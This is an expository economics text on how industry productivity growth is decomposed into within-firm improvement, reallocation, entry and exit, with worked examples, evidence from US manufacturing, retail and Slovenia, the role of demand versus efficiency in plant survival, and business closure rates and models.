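An industry's productivity can rise because its firms improve or because the more productive ones take business from the rest. A lot of business moves between firms. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, calculated that between 1977 and 1987 shrinking and closing American plants shed jobs equal to 46 percent of manufacturing employment, while growing and new plants added jobs equal to 39 percent. After subtracting the sector's overall decline, about three-quarters of this movement was between plants in the same narrow industry. Economists use accounting formulas to work out how much of an industry's productivity growth comes from such movement, and the answer depends a good deal on the formula.

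### The formulas

All of them start from the same definition. Industry productivity is the average of firms' log productivity, with larger firms counting for more:

$$\Phi_t = \sum_i s_{it}\,\varphi_{it}$$

Here $\varphi_{it}$ is the log productivity of firm $i$ in year $t$, and $s_{it}$ is its share of the industry's output or employment. Let 0 be the starting year, 1 the final year and $\Delta$ the change between them. Some firms continue throughout ($C$), some are new ($N$) and some exit ($X$). Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan split the industry's growth into five terms:

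$$\Delta\Phi = \underbrace{\sum_{C} s_{i0}\,\Delta\varphi_i}_{\text{within}} + \underbrace{\sum_{C} (\varphi_{i0}-\Phi_0)\,\Delta s_i}_{\text{between}} + \underbrace{\sum_{C} \Delta\varphi_i\,\Delta s_i}_{\text{cross}} + \underbrace{\sum_{N} s_{i1}(\varphi_{i1}-\Phi_0)}_{\text{entry}} + \underbrace{\sum_{X} s_{i0}(\Phi_0-\varphi_{i0})}_{\text{exit}}$$

The within term holds each firm's share at its starting value and counts only changes in productivity. The between term holds productivity at its starting value and counts only changes in share, so it is positive when firms that began above the average gain share. The cross term is positive when firms that become more productive also gain share. New and closing firms count according to how far their productivity is above or below the industry's starting average.

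The cross term is sensitive to bad data. If a clerk overstates a plant's output in the final year, its productivity and its share of output both jump, and the cross term rises although nothing happened. If the shares are shares of hours worked and the clerk overstates the hours, the plant's share rises while its productivity appears to fall, which pushes the cross term down. A formula based on work by Zvi Griliches and Haim Regev reduces the problem by using averages of the two years, marked here with bars:

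$$\Delta\Phi = \sum_{C} \bar s_i\,\Delta\varphi_i + \sum_{C} (\bar\varphi_i-\bar\Phi)\,\Delta s_i + \sum_{N} s_{i1}(\varphi_{i1}-\bar\Phi) + \sum_{X} s_{i0}(\bar\Phi-\varphi_{i0})$$

This decomposition has no separate cross term. It adds half of that term to the within part and half to the between part. The drawback is that the within part no longer holds shares fixed.

Steven Olley and Ariel Pakes took a different approach, which doesn't follow individual firms at all. They split the level of industry productivity in a single year:

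$$\Phi_t = \tilde\varphi_t + \sum_i (s_{it}-\tilde s_t)(\varphi_{it}-\tilde\varphi_t)$$

The tildes mark simple averages, in which a small firm counts as much as a large one. The sum on the right, usually called the covariance, is positive when the more productive firms are also the larger ones. A researcher can compute it without knowing which plants opened or closed, which is useful when the records are poor, but it doesn't show how much entry and exit each contributed.

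Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, added those two terms. They applied the Olley–Pakes split to the survivors alone and compared the other firms with them:

$$\Delta\Phi = \Delta\tilde\varphi_S + \Delta\mathrm{cov}_S + s_{N1}(\Phi_{N1}-\Phi_{S1}) + s_{X0}(\Phi_{S0}-\Phi_{X0})$$

$\Phi_S$, $\Phi_N$ and $\Phi_X$ are the average productivity of surviving, new and exiting firms, again weighted by size. New firms are compared with survivors in the final year, and exiting firms with survivors in the starting year.

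### A worked example

Consider an industry with three firms at the start and three at the end.

| Firm | Starting share | Starting log productivity | Final share | Final log productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.05 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.50 | closed | – |
| D | not yet open | – | 0.15 | 0.90 |

Industry productivity rises from 0.84 to 0.9775, a gain of 0.1375 log points or about 15 percent. In the Foster–Haltiwanger–Krizan formula, A and B start with a combined share of 0.80 and each improve by 0.05, so the within term is 0.040. A starts 0.16 above the average and gains 0.10 of the market, while B starts 0.04 below it and loses 0.05, so the between term is 0.016 + 0.002 = 0.018. The cross term is 0.0025. D's entry adds 0.15 × (0.90 − 0.84) = 0.009, and C's exit adds 0.20 × (0.84 − 0.50) = 0.068.

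| Formula | Survivors' own improvement | Shifts between survivors | Entry | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foster–Haltiwanger–Krizan | 0.040 | 0.0205 (with cross term) | 0.009 | 0.068 |
| Griliches–Regev | 0.041 | 0.016 | −0.001 | 0.082 |
| Melitz–Polanec | 0.050 | 0.016 | −0.014 | 0.085 |

D's entry counts as a gain in the top row because its productivity of 0.90 is above the industry's old average of 0.84. It counts as a loss in the bottom row because A and B have reached a combined average of 0.991 by the time D is open. With D included, the industry's average productivity is higher than it used to be but slightly lower than it would be with only A and B.

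The best firm grew and the worst one closed. In the original Olley–Pakes split, simple average productivity rises by 0.167, but the covariance falls by 0.029, as if resources had moved to worse firms. The covariance falls because C, the firm that closed, had been both the smallest and the least productive, so size and productivity lined up more closely while it was open.

Melitz and Polanec argue for their benchmark with a simple case. Suppose all firms are identical and improve at the same rate, and some close and are replaced at random. Industry productivity grows as it would have without turnover, so the measured contribution of turnover should be zero. The Foster–Haltiwanger–Krizan formula instead assigns entry a contribution equal to the growth rate times the new firms' market share. The Griliches–Regev formula assigns turnover about the same total contribution, but attributes half of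 it to exit.

The choice of formula matters more when an industry's productivity grows faster. Melitz and Polanec applied all three formulas to manufacturing firms in Slovenia, where value added per worker rose by 50 log points between 1995 and 2000, after the country had freed prices and privatized state firms. Entry contributed 9.9 points with the Foster–Haltiwanger–Krizan formula, 4.1 with Griliches–Regev and −2.3 with their own. From 1995 to 1996, the three estimates were all between −2.2 and −2.9. New firms were less productive than survivors in every year, but productivity was rising across firms, so the new firms in 2000 were well above the 1995 average.

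With their formula, shifts of employment between surviving firms accounted for about 12 points, or a quarter of the total, more than twice what the other two formulas give. Reallocation therefore did matter in Slovenia, and much more of it happened between surviving firms than the older methods suggest. Slovenia had just left central planning, so it probably had more misallocated resources than most economies.

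### American manufacturing

According to Foster and colleagues, TFP in the average manufacturing industry grew by 10.2 percent between 1977 and 1987. Their preferred formula attributes 48 percent of this growth to improvement within continuing plants, −8 percent to the between term, 34 percent to the cross term and 26 percent to net entry. The Griliches–Regev version attributes 65 percent to the within term, 10 percent to the between term and 25 percent to net entry. The large cross term may come partly from errors in recorded output, which would explain why the two formulas give different results for continuing plants but similar ones for net entry.

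Agreement between these two formulas is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because both compare newcomers with a benchmark that lies below the final year's level. The plants that closed had produced 22 percent of output in 1977 and were about 4 percent less productive than the plants that survived. Newcomers produced 21 percent of output in 1987. They were 9 percent more productive than the survivors had been in 1977, but the survivors had improved by 10 percent in the meantime. With the Melitz–Polanec benchmark, these averages give a contribution from net entry of roughly

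$$0.22 \times 0.04 - 0.21 \times 0.01 \approx 0.007$$

That is about 7 percent of the decade's growth instead of 26 percent. The published averages are rounded, so the figure could be a few percentage points higher or lower, but it can't be close to a quarter. Many manufacturing plants closed, but they were not much less productive than those that stayed open.

The gap looks much wider when measured by output per hour. Closing plants were 17 percent behind, partly because they tended to have less machinery per worker.

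Foster and colleagues repeated the calculation for three five-year periods. The table uses the Griliches–Regev version, which gave the steadier results. The last column is net entry's share multiplied by total growth.

| Period | TFP growth (percent) | Share within plants | Share between plants | Share from net entry | Net entry in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–82 | 2.7 | 49% | 26% | 25% | 0.7 |
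| 1982–87 | 7.3 | 78% | 8% | 14% | 1.0 |
| 1987–92 | 3.3 | 49% | 17% | 34% | 1.1 |
| 1977–87 | 10.2 | 65% | 10% | 25% | 2.6 |

Net entry's share of productivity growth was much higher in the two slow periods, mostly because continuing plants improved less. Foster and colleagues infer from the higher share that reallocation contributes more in downturns, but net entry's contribution in percentage points was lowest in 1977–82, a period that ended in a severe slump, and about the same in 1987–92 as in the boom of the mid-1980s.

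Net entry contributes 1.7 points when the decade's two five-year periods are added together, but 2.6 points when the decade is measured as a whole. Part of the difference comes from how the figures classify plants that open and then improve. If a plant opened in 1980 and improved until 1987, the five-year figures count its progress after 1982 as improvement within a continuing plant, while the ten-year figures count all its progress as entry. New and closing plants also make up a larger share of business over longer periods. In the studies that Foster and colleagues review, plants that closed within a year had about 2 percent of employment, and plants that closed within ten years had 28 percent. Studies of yearly changes therefore tend to find that net entry hardly matters, and studies of decades that it matters a lot, even when they cover the same industries.

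Foster and colleagues followed plants that opened between 1972 and 1977. In 1977, the new plants that would close within ten years were 2.4 percent less productive than established plants that would survive, and the new plants that would stay open were 1.7 percent less productive, a difference too small to rule out chance. By 1987 the surviving newcomers had gained about 3.5 percent relative to other plants. Most of the group's progress came from learning, and very little from the closure of its weaker members. Selection was much clearer in output per hour, where future closers were 18 percent behind established plants and future survivors only 6 percent behind.

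A plant that shrinks is not always losing to better ones. The average American steelworker worked in a mill with 7,000 workers in 1980 and 4,000 in 1985. Small mills were taking business from the old integrated works, but many of the old works also refitted, cut jobs and became more productive. Steel's output per hour grew by about 30 percent in the decade to 1987, and Foster and colleagues attribute 93 percent of that growth to improvement within continuing mills. The cross term was negative because the mills that improved most were cutting their workforces.

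Estimates from other countries and periods vary just as widely. In the studies Foster and colleagues compare, improvement within plants makes up 23 to 100 percent of TFP growth. Later studies that apply a single method to firms in several countries give more consistent results. In *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015) found that change within firms contributed more to productivity growth than shifts between them in France, Germany, Britain and the United States.

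### Shops and other services

Retail is an exception. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan reported in *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector* (2006) that virtually all of the growth in retail labour productivity in the 1990s came from new stores displacing much less productive ones. Their manufacturing study also covered one service industry, automobile repair, and net entry accounted for nearly all the growth there too.

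The retail results use sales per hour of work, not TFP, but that alone doesn't explain the contrast with manufacturing, where net entry's share was only slightly higher for output per hour (29 percent) than for TFP (26 percent). A more likely reason is that a factory can replace its machines, while a shop has trouble changing its site, its size or the firm that runs it. A better way of selling that requires a large store by a motorway and a national warehouse system therefore spreads through new stores.

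Those new stores often belonged to old firms. *National Chains and Trends in Retail Productivity Dispersion* traced the growing share of work done in chain stores, and an early version of the 2006 study, *The Link Between Aggregate and Micro Productivity Growth*, found that much of the reallocation between stores was within firms. The figure for stores therefore overstates how much of retail's growth came from one firm outcompeting another, because a chain that replaces a small shop with a big one adds to both exit and entry.

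Sales per hour also depend on how busy a store is. A store needs some staff even when no customers come, so a well-placed store sells more per hour than an equally well-run one on a quiet street. The working paper includes a simulation with plausible values for this fixed staffing, in which measured productivity had a correlation of 0.80 with a store's demand and 0.61 with its efficiency. The problem at some of the stores that closed may have been location more than management.

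### When prices are known

The manufacturing results are also based on sales figures, which reflect prices as well as efficiency. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2005), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, could correct for this in eleven products, such as concrete and white bread, whose census records include quantities. Average productivity rose by 5.1 percent over five years. Improvement within continuing plants accounted for 3.4 to 4.0 percentage points of that, depending on the formula and the measure of productivity.

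Net entry contributed about 1.35 points when productivity was measured in physical terms and 0.9 when it was measured by revenue. New plants charged lower prices, by more than 5 percent when larger plants were given more weight, so revenue productivity understated their efficiency. Total growth is the same with either measure, because with suitable weights the price differences between plants cancel out in the industry average. The revenue-based breakdown must therefore assign the other 0.45 points to a different component. In the Foster–Haltiwanger–Krizan formula this is the cross term, because young plants raise their prices as they age, which makes their revenue productivity and market share rise together.

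In these industries, new plants also had higher physical productivity than incumbents in the same year, so their entry would count as a gain even against the benchmark Melitz and Polanec use. If new plants in other industries also charged less than established ones, the rough figure of 7 percent for all manufacturing is too low.

Blackwood, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Macro and Micro Dynamics of Productivity*, compared two other common ways of estimating productivity from sales data. The two measures were highly correlated and predicted growth and survival about equally well, but they led to quite different conclusions about how efficiently American manufacturing allocates its resources. In an earlier version of that work, Foster, Grim and Haltiwanger found that reallocation contributed significantly to productivity growth under every approach they tried, although the size of the contribution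 varied.

### Inferring innovation from jobs

In *How Destructive Is Innovation?* (2019), Chang-Tai Hsieh, Peter Klenow and Daniel Garcia-Macia used a model to infer the sources of growth from changes in employment at private nonfarm businesses in the United States between 1983 and 2013, rather than from productivity records. In the model, a firm can improve its own products, take over a rival's product by making a better version, or invent something new. Each affects employment differently. A firm that loses a product to a rival loses a large part of its workforce at once, while gradual improvement changes employment by small amounts.

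Very large job gains and losses were rarer than they would be if firms mostly took products from one another, so Garcia-Macia and his co-authors concluded that firms' improvements to their own products contributed more to growth than displacing rivals did. They also attributed most growth to established firms, because firms less than five years old employed a modest share of workers. Both conclusions depend on the model's link between the quality of a firm's products and how many people it employs. Neither conclusion contradicts the retail results, since a new store in an old chain is not a new firm.

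### Why a share of growth is not an effect

If no plant had opened or closed, the growth lost could have been more or less than the net entry share of 26 percent, because the surviving plants might have behaved differently. Some survivors probably improved in response to the threat from new plants, and the formulas count those gains as within-plant growth. Others might have bought the new technology themselves if no entrant had brought it in, in which case entry caused less growth than its share suggests.

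The formulas' results also depend on which firm owns each plant. Suppose firm C's owner in the worked example had refitted the plant instead of closing it, raising its log productivity from 0.50 to 0.90 and keeping 15 percent of the market. The industry would still have ended up with three producers with the same sizes and productivity levels, and growth would still be 0.1375. But net entry's contribution in the Foster–Haltiwanger–Krizan formula would drop from 0.077 to zero, and the within term would triple from 0.040 to 0.120. Customers would see no difference, but C's owner and workers would face a change in how the plant is run instead of a closure.

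## Whether firms survive by being productive or by being profitable

The American factories that closed between 1977 and 1987 were only about 4 percent less productive than those that stayed open, although productivity gaps within most industries are many times larger. Part of the reason is that owners usually close a plant because it has stopped making money. Its profit depends on what customers will pay as well as on how efficiently it runs. Foster and colleagues measured the two influences separately for eleven products with known prices and concluded that demand mattered more for survival than efficiency did.

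### A model with cost and demand

In Syverson's model of substitution, plants differ only in unit cost. Foster and colleagues add a second difference. Each plant has a demand level $\delta_i$, the number of dollars per unit that buyers will pay for its version of the product above or below a common baseline. Its unit cost $c_i$ is the price of its inputs divided by its physical productivity. The plant earns most by charging

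$$p_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(A + \delta_i + c_i\right)$$

where $A$ is the same for every plant and falls as rivals become cheaper or more numerous. The plant's price therefore rises by half of any extra cost, and by half of any extra amount that buyers are willing to pay. Subtracting cost leaves a margin of $\tfrac{1}{2}(A + \delta_i - c_i)$ on each unit. The number of units sold is that margin divided by $\gamma$, which again measures how poorly one plant's product substitutes for another's. Profit is margin times sales:

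$$\pi_i = \frac{1}{4\gamma}\left(A + \delta_i - c_i\right)^2$$

Cost and demand affect profit only through the difference $\delta_i - c_i$. A plant closes if this difference falls below $-A$, because it then cannot sell anything for more than it costs to make. As in Syverson's model, entry determines how tough competition is and therefore the value of $A$.

Plant 1 can therefore survive tougher competition than plant 2 if

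$$\delta_1 - \delta_2 > c_1 - c_2$$

A plant with higher costs outlasts one with lower costs if buyers will pay enough extra for its product to cover the difference. Suppose Northside still bakes a loaf for $2.00 and Southside for $2.50, but people will pay 70 cents more for Southside's bread.

| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Unit cost | $2.00 | $2.50 |
| Extra that buyers will pay | $0 | $0.70 |
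| Price if $A$ = $2.20 | $2.10 | $2.70 |
| Margin if $A$ = $2.20 | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| Margin if $A$ = $1.90 | closes | $0.05 |

With $A$ at $2.20, Southside sells twice as many loaves as Northside and makes four times the profit. If new bakeries then open and push $A$ down to $1.90, Northside closes and Southside survives. A researcher with only sales figures would not be surprised, because before the new bakeries opened Southside took in $1.08 for every dollar of inputs and Northside took in $1.05. The researcher would need loaf counts to see that Northside was the more efficient bakery.

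### Measuring demand

To test the model, Foster and colleagues needed products that differ little from plant to plant. They chose boxes, white bread, carbon black, roasted coffee, ready-mixed concrete, oak flooring, gasoline, block ice, processed ice, hardwood plywood and raw cane sugar. Their sample has about 17,700 observations, each covering one plant in one census year, from the five censuses between 1977 and 1997. More than two-thirds of the observations are of concrete plants. The researchers kept only plants that earned at least half of their revenue from the product, and left out very small plants, typically those with fewer than five employees, because the Census Bureau fills in most of their figures.

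A plant's demand level is harder to measure than its price, since a plant that sells a lot may be popular or merely cheap. For each product, the researchers estimated

$$\ln q_{it} = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 \ln p_{it} + \alpha_2 \ln(\text{local income}) + \text{year effects} + \eta_{it}$$

An ordinary regression underestimates how strongly price affects quantity, $\alpha_1$, because popular plants can charge more and still sell more. The researchers needed price differences unrelated to popularity, so they used those that come from physical productivity. An efficient concrete plant charges less because its costs are low, so its extra sales show how buyers respond to a lower price. Economists call such a variable an instrument. Using it changed the estimate of $\alpha_1$ for concrete from −0.83 to −5.93, which means that a plant with a 1 percent higher price sells about 6 percent less.

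A plant's demand level is how much more or less it sells than expected from its price and the year. The difference can reflect nearby construction, better service, small differences in quality, or anything else that brings in customers.

The method assumes that a plant's physical productivity is unrelated to its popularity with buyers, so its estimates of demand are almost uncorrelated with productivity. If plants often spend more on production to please buyers, this assumption is wrong and the estimates miss part of what those plants gain. The study can show that cost and demand both affect survival, but not how often extra cost brings extra demand.

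Plants differed much more in demand than in efficiency. The standard deviation was 0.26 log points for physical productivity, 0.22 for revenue productivity, 0.18 for price and 1.16 for demand. At the same price, a plant with demand one standard deviation above average sold about three times as much as one with average demand. More efficient plants tended to charge less, as the model predicts, with a correlation of −0.54 between physical productivity and price.

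### What predicted closure

About 20 percent of the plants closed before the next census, five years later. Closing plants had about 2 percent lower physical productivity than continuing plants and charged almost the same prices, but they sold 30 percent less than expected at those prices. If productivity and demand each followed a bell curve, with the same spread in both groups as among all plants, a random closing plant would be less physically productive than a random survivor 52 percent of the time and have weaker demand 59 percent of the time.

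Foster and colleagues then estimated how much each characteristic lowers a plant's chance of closing within five years. The table gives the reduction in percentage points.

| Characteristic | Per log point | Per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue productivity alone | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Physical productivity alone | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Price alone | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Physical productivity, with price held fixed | 6.2 | 1.6 |
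| Price, with physical productivity held fixed | 6.9 | 1.2 |
| Physical productivity, with demand held fixed | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Demand, with physical productivity held fixed | 4.7 | 5.0 |

These figures are from the 2005 working paper. In the last two rows, multiplying the effect per log point by the standard deviation gives 0.9 and 5.5 instead of 1.2 and 5.0, which would increase demand's lead. Foster and colleagues kept their main conclusions about productivity and prices in the 2008 *American Economic Review* version. White and colleagues, who later reworked the data, started from the same 4.0 points for physical productivity.

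The model helps explain why the effect of productivity is about one and a half times as large when price is held fixed. A plant with higher costs normally charges more. If it charges only as much as a lower-cost rival, buyers must like its product less, so it has both higher costs and weaker demand. In the pricing formula, an extra dollar of cost at an unchanged price implies a dollar less of demand, so $\delta_i - c_i$ falls by two dollars. The estimate with demand held fixed, 3.4 points, is therefore the better guide to the effect of a practice that raises a plant's costs but makes no difference to its buyers.

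Demand predicts survival better than efficiency does, mainly because plants differ so much in demand. Per log point, the effect of demand is only slightly larger than that of efficiency, which is odd because efficiency should matter far more. With a constant price elasticity of 5.93, a concrete plant's operating profit would rise by about 5 percent if the plant became 1 percent more efficient, but by only 1 percent if demand rose by 1 percent.

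One likely explanation is that efficiency gaps fade sooner than demand gaps. Foster and colleagues found a yearly persistence of 0.79 for physical productivity and 0.91 for demand, so half of an efficiency gap disappears in about three years and half of a demand gap in about seven. When plants are weighted by size, demand's persistence rises to 0.97, and half of a gap takes about twenty years to disappear. An owner may therefore keep an inefficient plant open in the hope that it recovers, but close one that has lost its customers. Errors in the records probably also weaken the estimated effect of efficiency, although demand is measured with error too. For both reasons, a lasting increase in costs should raise the chance of closing by more than 3.4 percentage points per log point.

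### How long customers take to win

An established plant also has an advantage over a cheaper newcomer because it can sell more at the same price. New plants sold about 43 percent less than plants at least fifteen years old that charged the same price. The gap was 33 percent for plants that had first appeared in the census five years earlier and 27 percent for those that had first appeared ten years earlier. The new plants were, if anything, slightly more efficient than the old ones. These figures compare different plants, so some of the narrowing with age may come from the closure of unpopular newcomers.

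In *The Slow Growth of New Plants*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2016) found that even in commodity-like markets, new plants are small because demand for their output is weak, not because they are less productive. In their model, a plant builds up demand over time.

By the earlier study's estimates, an old plant's demand advantage over a new one lowers its chance of closing within five years by about 2.6 percentage points, more than twice the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in efficiency. An old plant with high costs can therefore stay in business for years after more efficient competitors open nearby.

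### Why reported profit may not predict survival

Foster and colleagues infer profitability from cost and demand, and do not test whether plants with higher reported profits survive longer. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri ran that test in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?* (2017), using the Kauffman Firm Survey, which followed a representative sample of independent American businesses founded in 2004 through their first eight years. Firms with higher labour productivity were more likely to survive, but profitability had no significant effect, which seems to contradict the model.

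Dosi and colleagues found that productivity and profitability together contributed only modestly to explaining which firms closed. They measured each variable's contribution with the Shapley value, which averages what the variable adds to their statistical model's explanatory power over every order in which the variables could be included.

The two studies disagree less about profit than they appear to, because they use "productivity" to mean different things. A survey that covers both restaurants and software firms has to measure output in money, since the firms share no physical unit of output. A firm that charges high prices then looks productive, so labour productivity captures part of what Foster and colleagues call demand. It also overlaps with profit, because a firm that earns more per worker and pays the same wages has more left over. Profitability may therefore explain little more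 once the regression includes productivity.

Reported profit is also a poor measure of a young firm's prospects. A new café may lose money for two years because it keeps prices low and advertises to attract regular customers. Another may report a profit only because its owner takes almost no salary, and close when she finds a job. In the model, a plant's cost and demand never change, so its profit this year perfectly predicts its profit in ten years. Real owners have to estimate their future profit, and those with a new business have few past results to base the estimate on.

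The two samples also contain different kinds of businesses. Dosi and colleagues studied new firms, and they cite an estimate that new American service firms outnumber new manufacturers by about eight to one. The eleven-product sample is mostly established factories, whose owners have had time to find out whether the factories can make money.

Established manufacturers can also be profitable without coming to dominate their industry. In *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence*, Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues studied Italian and French manufacturing firms with at least 20 employees between 1989 and 2004. They measured profitability as value added minus labour costs, divided by sales. More productive firms were persistently more profitable, but both productivity and profitability were at most weakly related to sales growth. Efficient firms in these industries seem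 to have kept much of their advantage as profit instead of using it to take customers from weaker rivals.

### Costly practices that buyers value

Suppose a practice adds $k$ dollars to a firm's unit cost and $v$ dollars to what buyers will pay for each unit. In the model, the firm's sales change by

$$\Delta q = \frac{v - k}{2\gamma}$$

Westside, the bakery where a second baker inspects every tray, might spend 40 cents a loaf on inspection. If customers will pay 30 cents more for inspected bread, Westside loses only as many sales as a bakery whose costs are 10 cents a loaf higher than its rivals'. If they will pay 50 cents more, Westside grows, even though the census would record it as one of the less efficient bakeries in town. The same arithmetic would apply to human review of an AI system's work, if customers valued it. But customers have to know about the checking or notice its results,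 because otherwise it adds to cost without increasing demand.

Westside might also survive if its customers don't care about the inspections and come because the shop is next to the station. It can stay open as long as $A + \delta_i - c_i$ is positive, whatever the source of its demand. If they come for the location, the owner would save 40 cents a loaf by ending the inspections and wouldn't lose any customers. If customers will pay 50 cents for the inspections, ending them would lower her profit.

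## How often firms close, by age, size and productivity

An established business seldom closes in any given year, so a bakery like Westside may keep its costly inspections for years before its owner has to choose between dropping them and closing. Young businesses close much more often. About 1.2 million American establishments closed permanently in 2023, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026). The 1.3 million new establishments made up 14.2 percent of the total, so about 13 percent of establishments closed that year.

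A survival curve shows what share of a group of businesses is still open at each age. If the group loses the same fraction $h$ every year, the share left after $t$ years is

$$S(t) = (1-h)^t$$

and half of the group has closed after

$$T = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-h)}$$

years. This is the group's half-life, counting only closures. At 13 percent a year it comes to 5.0 years.

If 13 percent of new establishments closed each year, 87 percent would be open after one year, about half after five and 25 percent after ten. Of the private establishments that opened in March 2013, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found 79.6 percent open after one year, 50.6 percent after five and 34.7 percent after ten. Their annual closure rate was therefore above 13 percent at first and lower later.

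### Age and size

The table shows yearly exit rates calculated from the official survival figures. The first five rows follow the establishments that opened in 2013. The sixth uses the SBA Office of Advocacy's average for 1994 to 2022, and the last uses establishments that opened in 1994.

| Year of life | Share still open at the end | Yearly exit rate | Half-life if that rate continued |
|---|---|---|---|
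| 1st | 79.6% | 20.4% | 3.0 years |
| 2nd | 68.9% | 13.4% | 4.8 years |
| 3rd | 61.4% | 10.9% | 6.0 years |
| 5th | 50.6% | 8.5% | 7.8 years |
| 10th | 34.7% | 7.7% | 8.6 years |
| 11th to 15th | 25.5% | 5.3% | 13 years |
| 16th to 23rd | 18.0% | 4.5% | 15 years |

US business survival rates have barely changed in three decades. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open* (2018) gives a one-year survival rate of 79.6 percent for the 1994 group, the same as for the 2013 group. *Half of new US companies disappear within 5 years* (Rim, 2025) reports that 51.6 percent of businesses founded in March 2019 were still operating five years later, although the pandemic began during their first year.

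Survival rates vary more between industries than between decades. Of the manufacturing establishments that opened in 2013, 43.6 percent were still in business ten years later, compared with 29.1 percent in information and 24.5 percent in mining and oil and gas extraction. The survival rate in the extraction group fell by 15.3 percentage points from 2015 to 2016, after the price of oil collapsed. A well-run driller that closed that year might have survived for less time than a badly run one that opened a few years earlier.

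Small establishments close more often than large ones. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026), 284,000 establishments closed for good in the first quarter of 2025, eliminating 809,000 jobs. That is fewer than three jobs per closure, while the average private establishment had about 14 workers. The closures amounted to about 3 percent of establishments but only about 0.6 percent of private jobs.

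Size and age are hard to separate in such totals because young establishments are usually small. Grimoldby (2026), in *The Age of Oregon's Private Business Establishments*, reports that establishments less than a year old made up 11 percent of American establishments in March 2025 but employed 3 percent of the workers. Those that had opened before March 1993 made up 14 percent and employed 38 percent. Survivors also grow. Issues in Labor Statistics (2010) reports that only 26 percent of the establishments that opened in March 1994 were left by 2009, but they employed 62 percent as many people as the whole group had at the start. Average size was about 7 workers for the whole group at the start and about 17 for the survivors in 2009.

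Closures account for a small part of the job losses in any quarter. In the last quarter of 2025, closing establishments shed 1.4 million jobs and shrinking ones shed 5.8 million. In manufacturing, closing plants accounted for 13 percent of the losses. Some of the shrinkage is seasonal and reverses within months, so the quarterly figures overstate how much it contributes to lasting change. Even so, a count of closures is a poor measure of how much business moves between firms.

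### Closures, mergers and lost branches

The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats an establishment as dead once it has reported no employees for four consecutive quarters, so a beach café that shuts every winter doesn't count. A bakery that changes hands shouldn't count either, but the new owner may report under a different number. The Bureau matches between 95 and 97 percent of continuing establishments by their identification numbers. For the rest, it looks for a record of the sale, then compares names, addresses and telephone numbers, and then has an analyst examine any still unmatched. A sale it misses is counted as one closure and one opening, and the Bureau acknowledges that failed links can overstate both. Stats NZ, New Zealand's statistical office, likewise excludes mergers, break-ups and other restructuring from the births it uses to calculate survival, according to its *Business* tables.

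Firms are harder to track than establishments because a merger can remove a firm without closing any establishment, and a chain can close branches and stay in business. Establishments that closed in the third quarter of 2025 had employed 1.49 million people, compared with 0.96 million for firms that closed. Roughly a third of the jobs lost through closing establishments were therefore in firms that stayed in business. Those firms may have closed a site because it was inefficient, badly located or redundant.

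The Census Bureau publishes a second set of figures, the Business Dynamics Statistics, which run from 1978 to 2023 and cover the openings and closings of both firms and establishments. *New U.S. Business Establishments* (2026), a Census working paper, found that by 2023 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted roughly 1.6 million more private establishments than the Census Bureau did. Many of these provide services to elderly and disabled people and are missing from the Census Bureau's list. Many firms also have more sites listed in the Labor data. Because the counts differ, dividing one agency's closures by the other's total would give the wrong exit rate.

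### Two models of who closes

Economists usually explain the survival curve with one of two models. In the first, from Boyan Jovanovic's *Selection and the Evolution of Industry* (1982), each firm has a fixed level of efficiency that its owner does not know. The firm's yearly results depend partly on efficiency and partly on luck. After each year, the owner revises her estimate of the firm's efficiency. She expands the firm if the estimate rises and closes it if the estimate falls so far that she could do better elsewhere.

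A simple version shows why this weeds out firms early. Suppose a newcomer's log efficiency $\theta$ comes from a bell curve with mean zero, and that each year's result $x_t$ equals $\theta$ plus luck, with luck varying as much as efficiency does. After $n$ years, the best estimate of $\theta$ is

$$\hat\theta_n = \frac{x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n}{n+1}$$

A result of −0.6 in the first year lowers the estimate by 0.3. The same result in the tenth year, after nine average ones, lowers it by only about 0.05. Bad results close new firms because their owners have few other results to judge by. But a new owner also has more to learn by waiting, so she may stay open at an estimate that would lead the owner of an older firm to close.

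Dosi and colleagues point out in their review of these theories that a group of firms in Jovanovic's model becomes more productive with age even though no individual firm improves. They also object that competition plays little part in the model, because owners foresee how their firms will fare and leave voluntarily. The objection has some force for a firm with a lasting cost handicap. An owner who doesn't connect her poor results with her own practices, like many of the Indian mill owners in the management trial, may wait far longer to close than the model predicts.

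Hugo Hopenhayn's model, in *Entry, Exit, and Firm Dynamics in Long Run Equilibrium* (1992), makes the opposite assumption. Owners know exactly how productive they are today, but productivity keeps changing. A firm with productivity $\varphi$ is worth

$$V(\varphi) = \pi(\varphi) + \beta \max\{0,\; E[V(\varphi') \mid \varphi]\}$$

Here $\pi$ is this year's profit after fixed costs, $\varphi'$ is next year's productivity, and $\beta$ is the weight the owner gives to next year's money. The zero is what the owner gets by closing. Since a productive firm is likely to be productive next year too, there is a cutoff $\varphi^*$ below which staying open is worth less than zero, so the firm closes. A firm above the cutoff may be losing money, but its owner keeps it open because its productivity may recover.

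Both models predict that small firms close more often. In Jovanovic's model, owners with low estimates of their firms' productivity keep them small, and in Hopenhayn's, small firms are closer to the cutoff. Both can also explain why young firms close more often, although Hopenhayn's needs new firms to start closer to the cutoff than established firms are. The models differ on firms of the same size but different ages. In Hopenhayn's, these firms have the same productivity and therefore the same chance of closing. In Jovanovic's, the younger firm's prospects are less certain, so a bad year can more easily persuade its owner to close.

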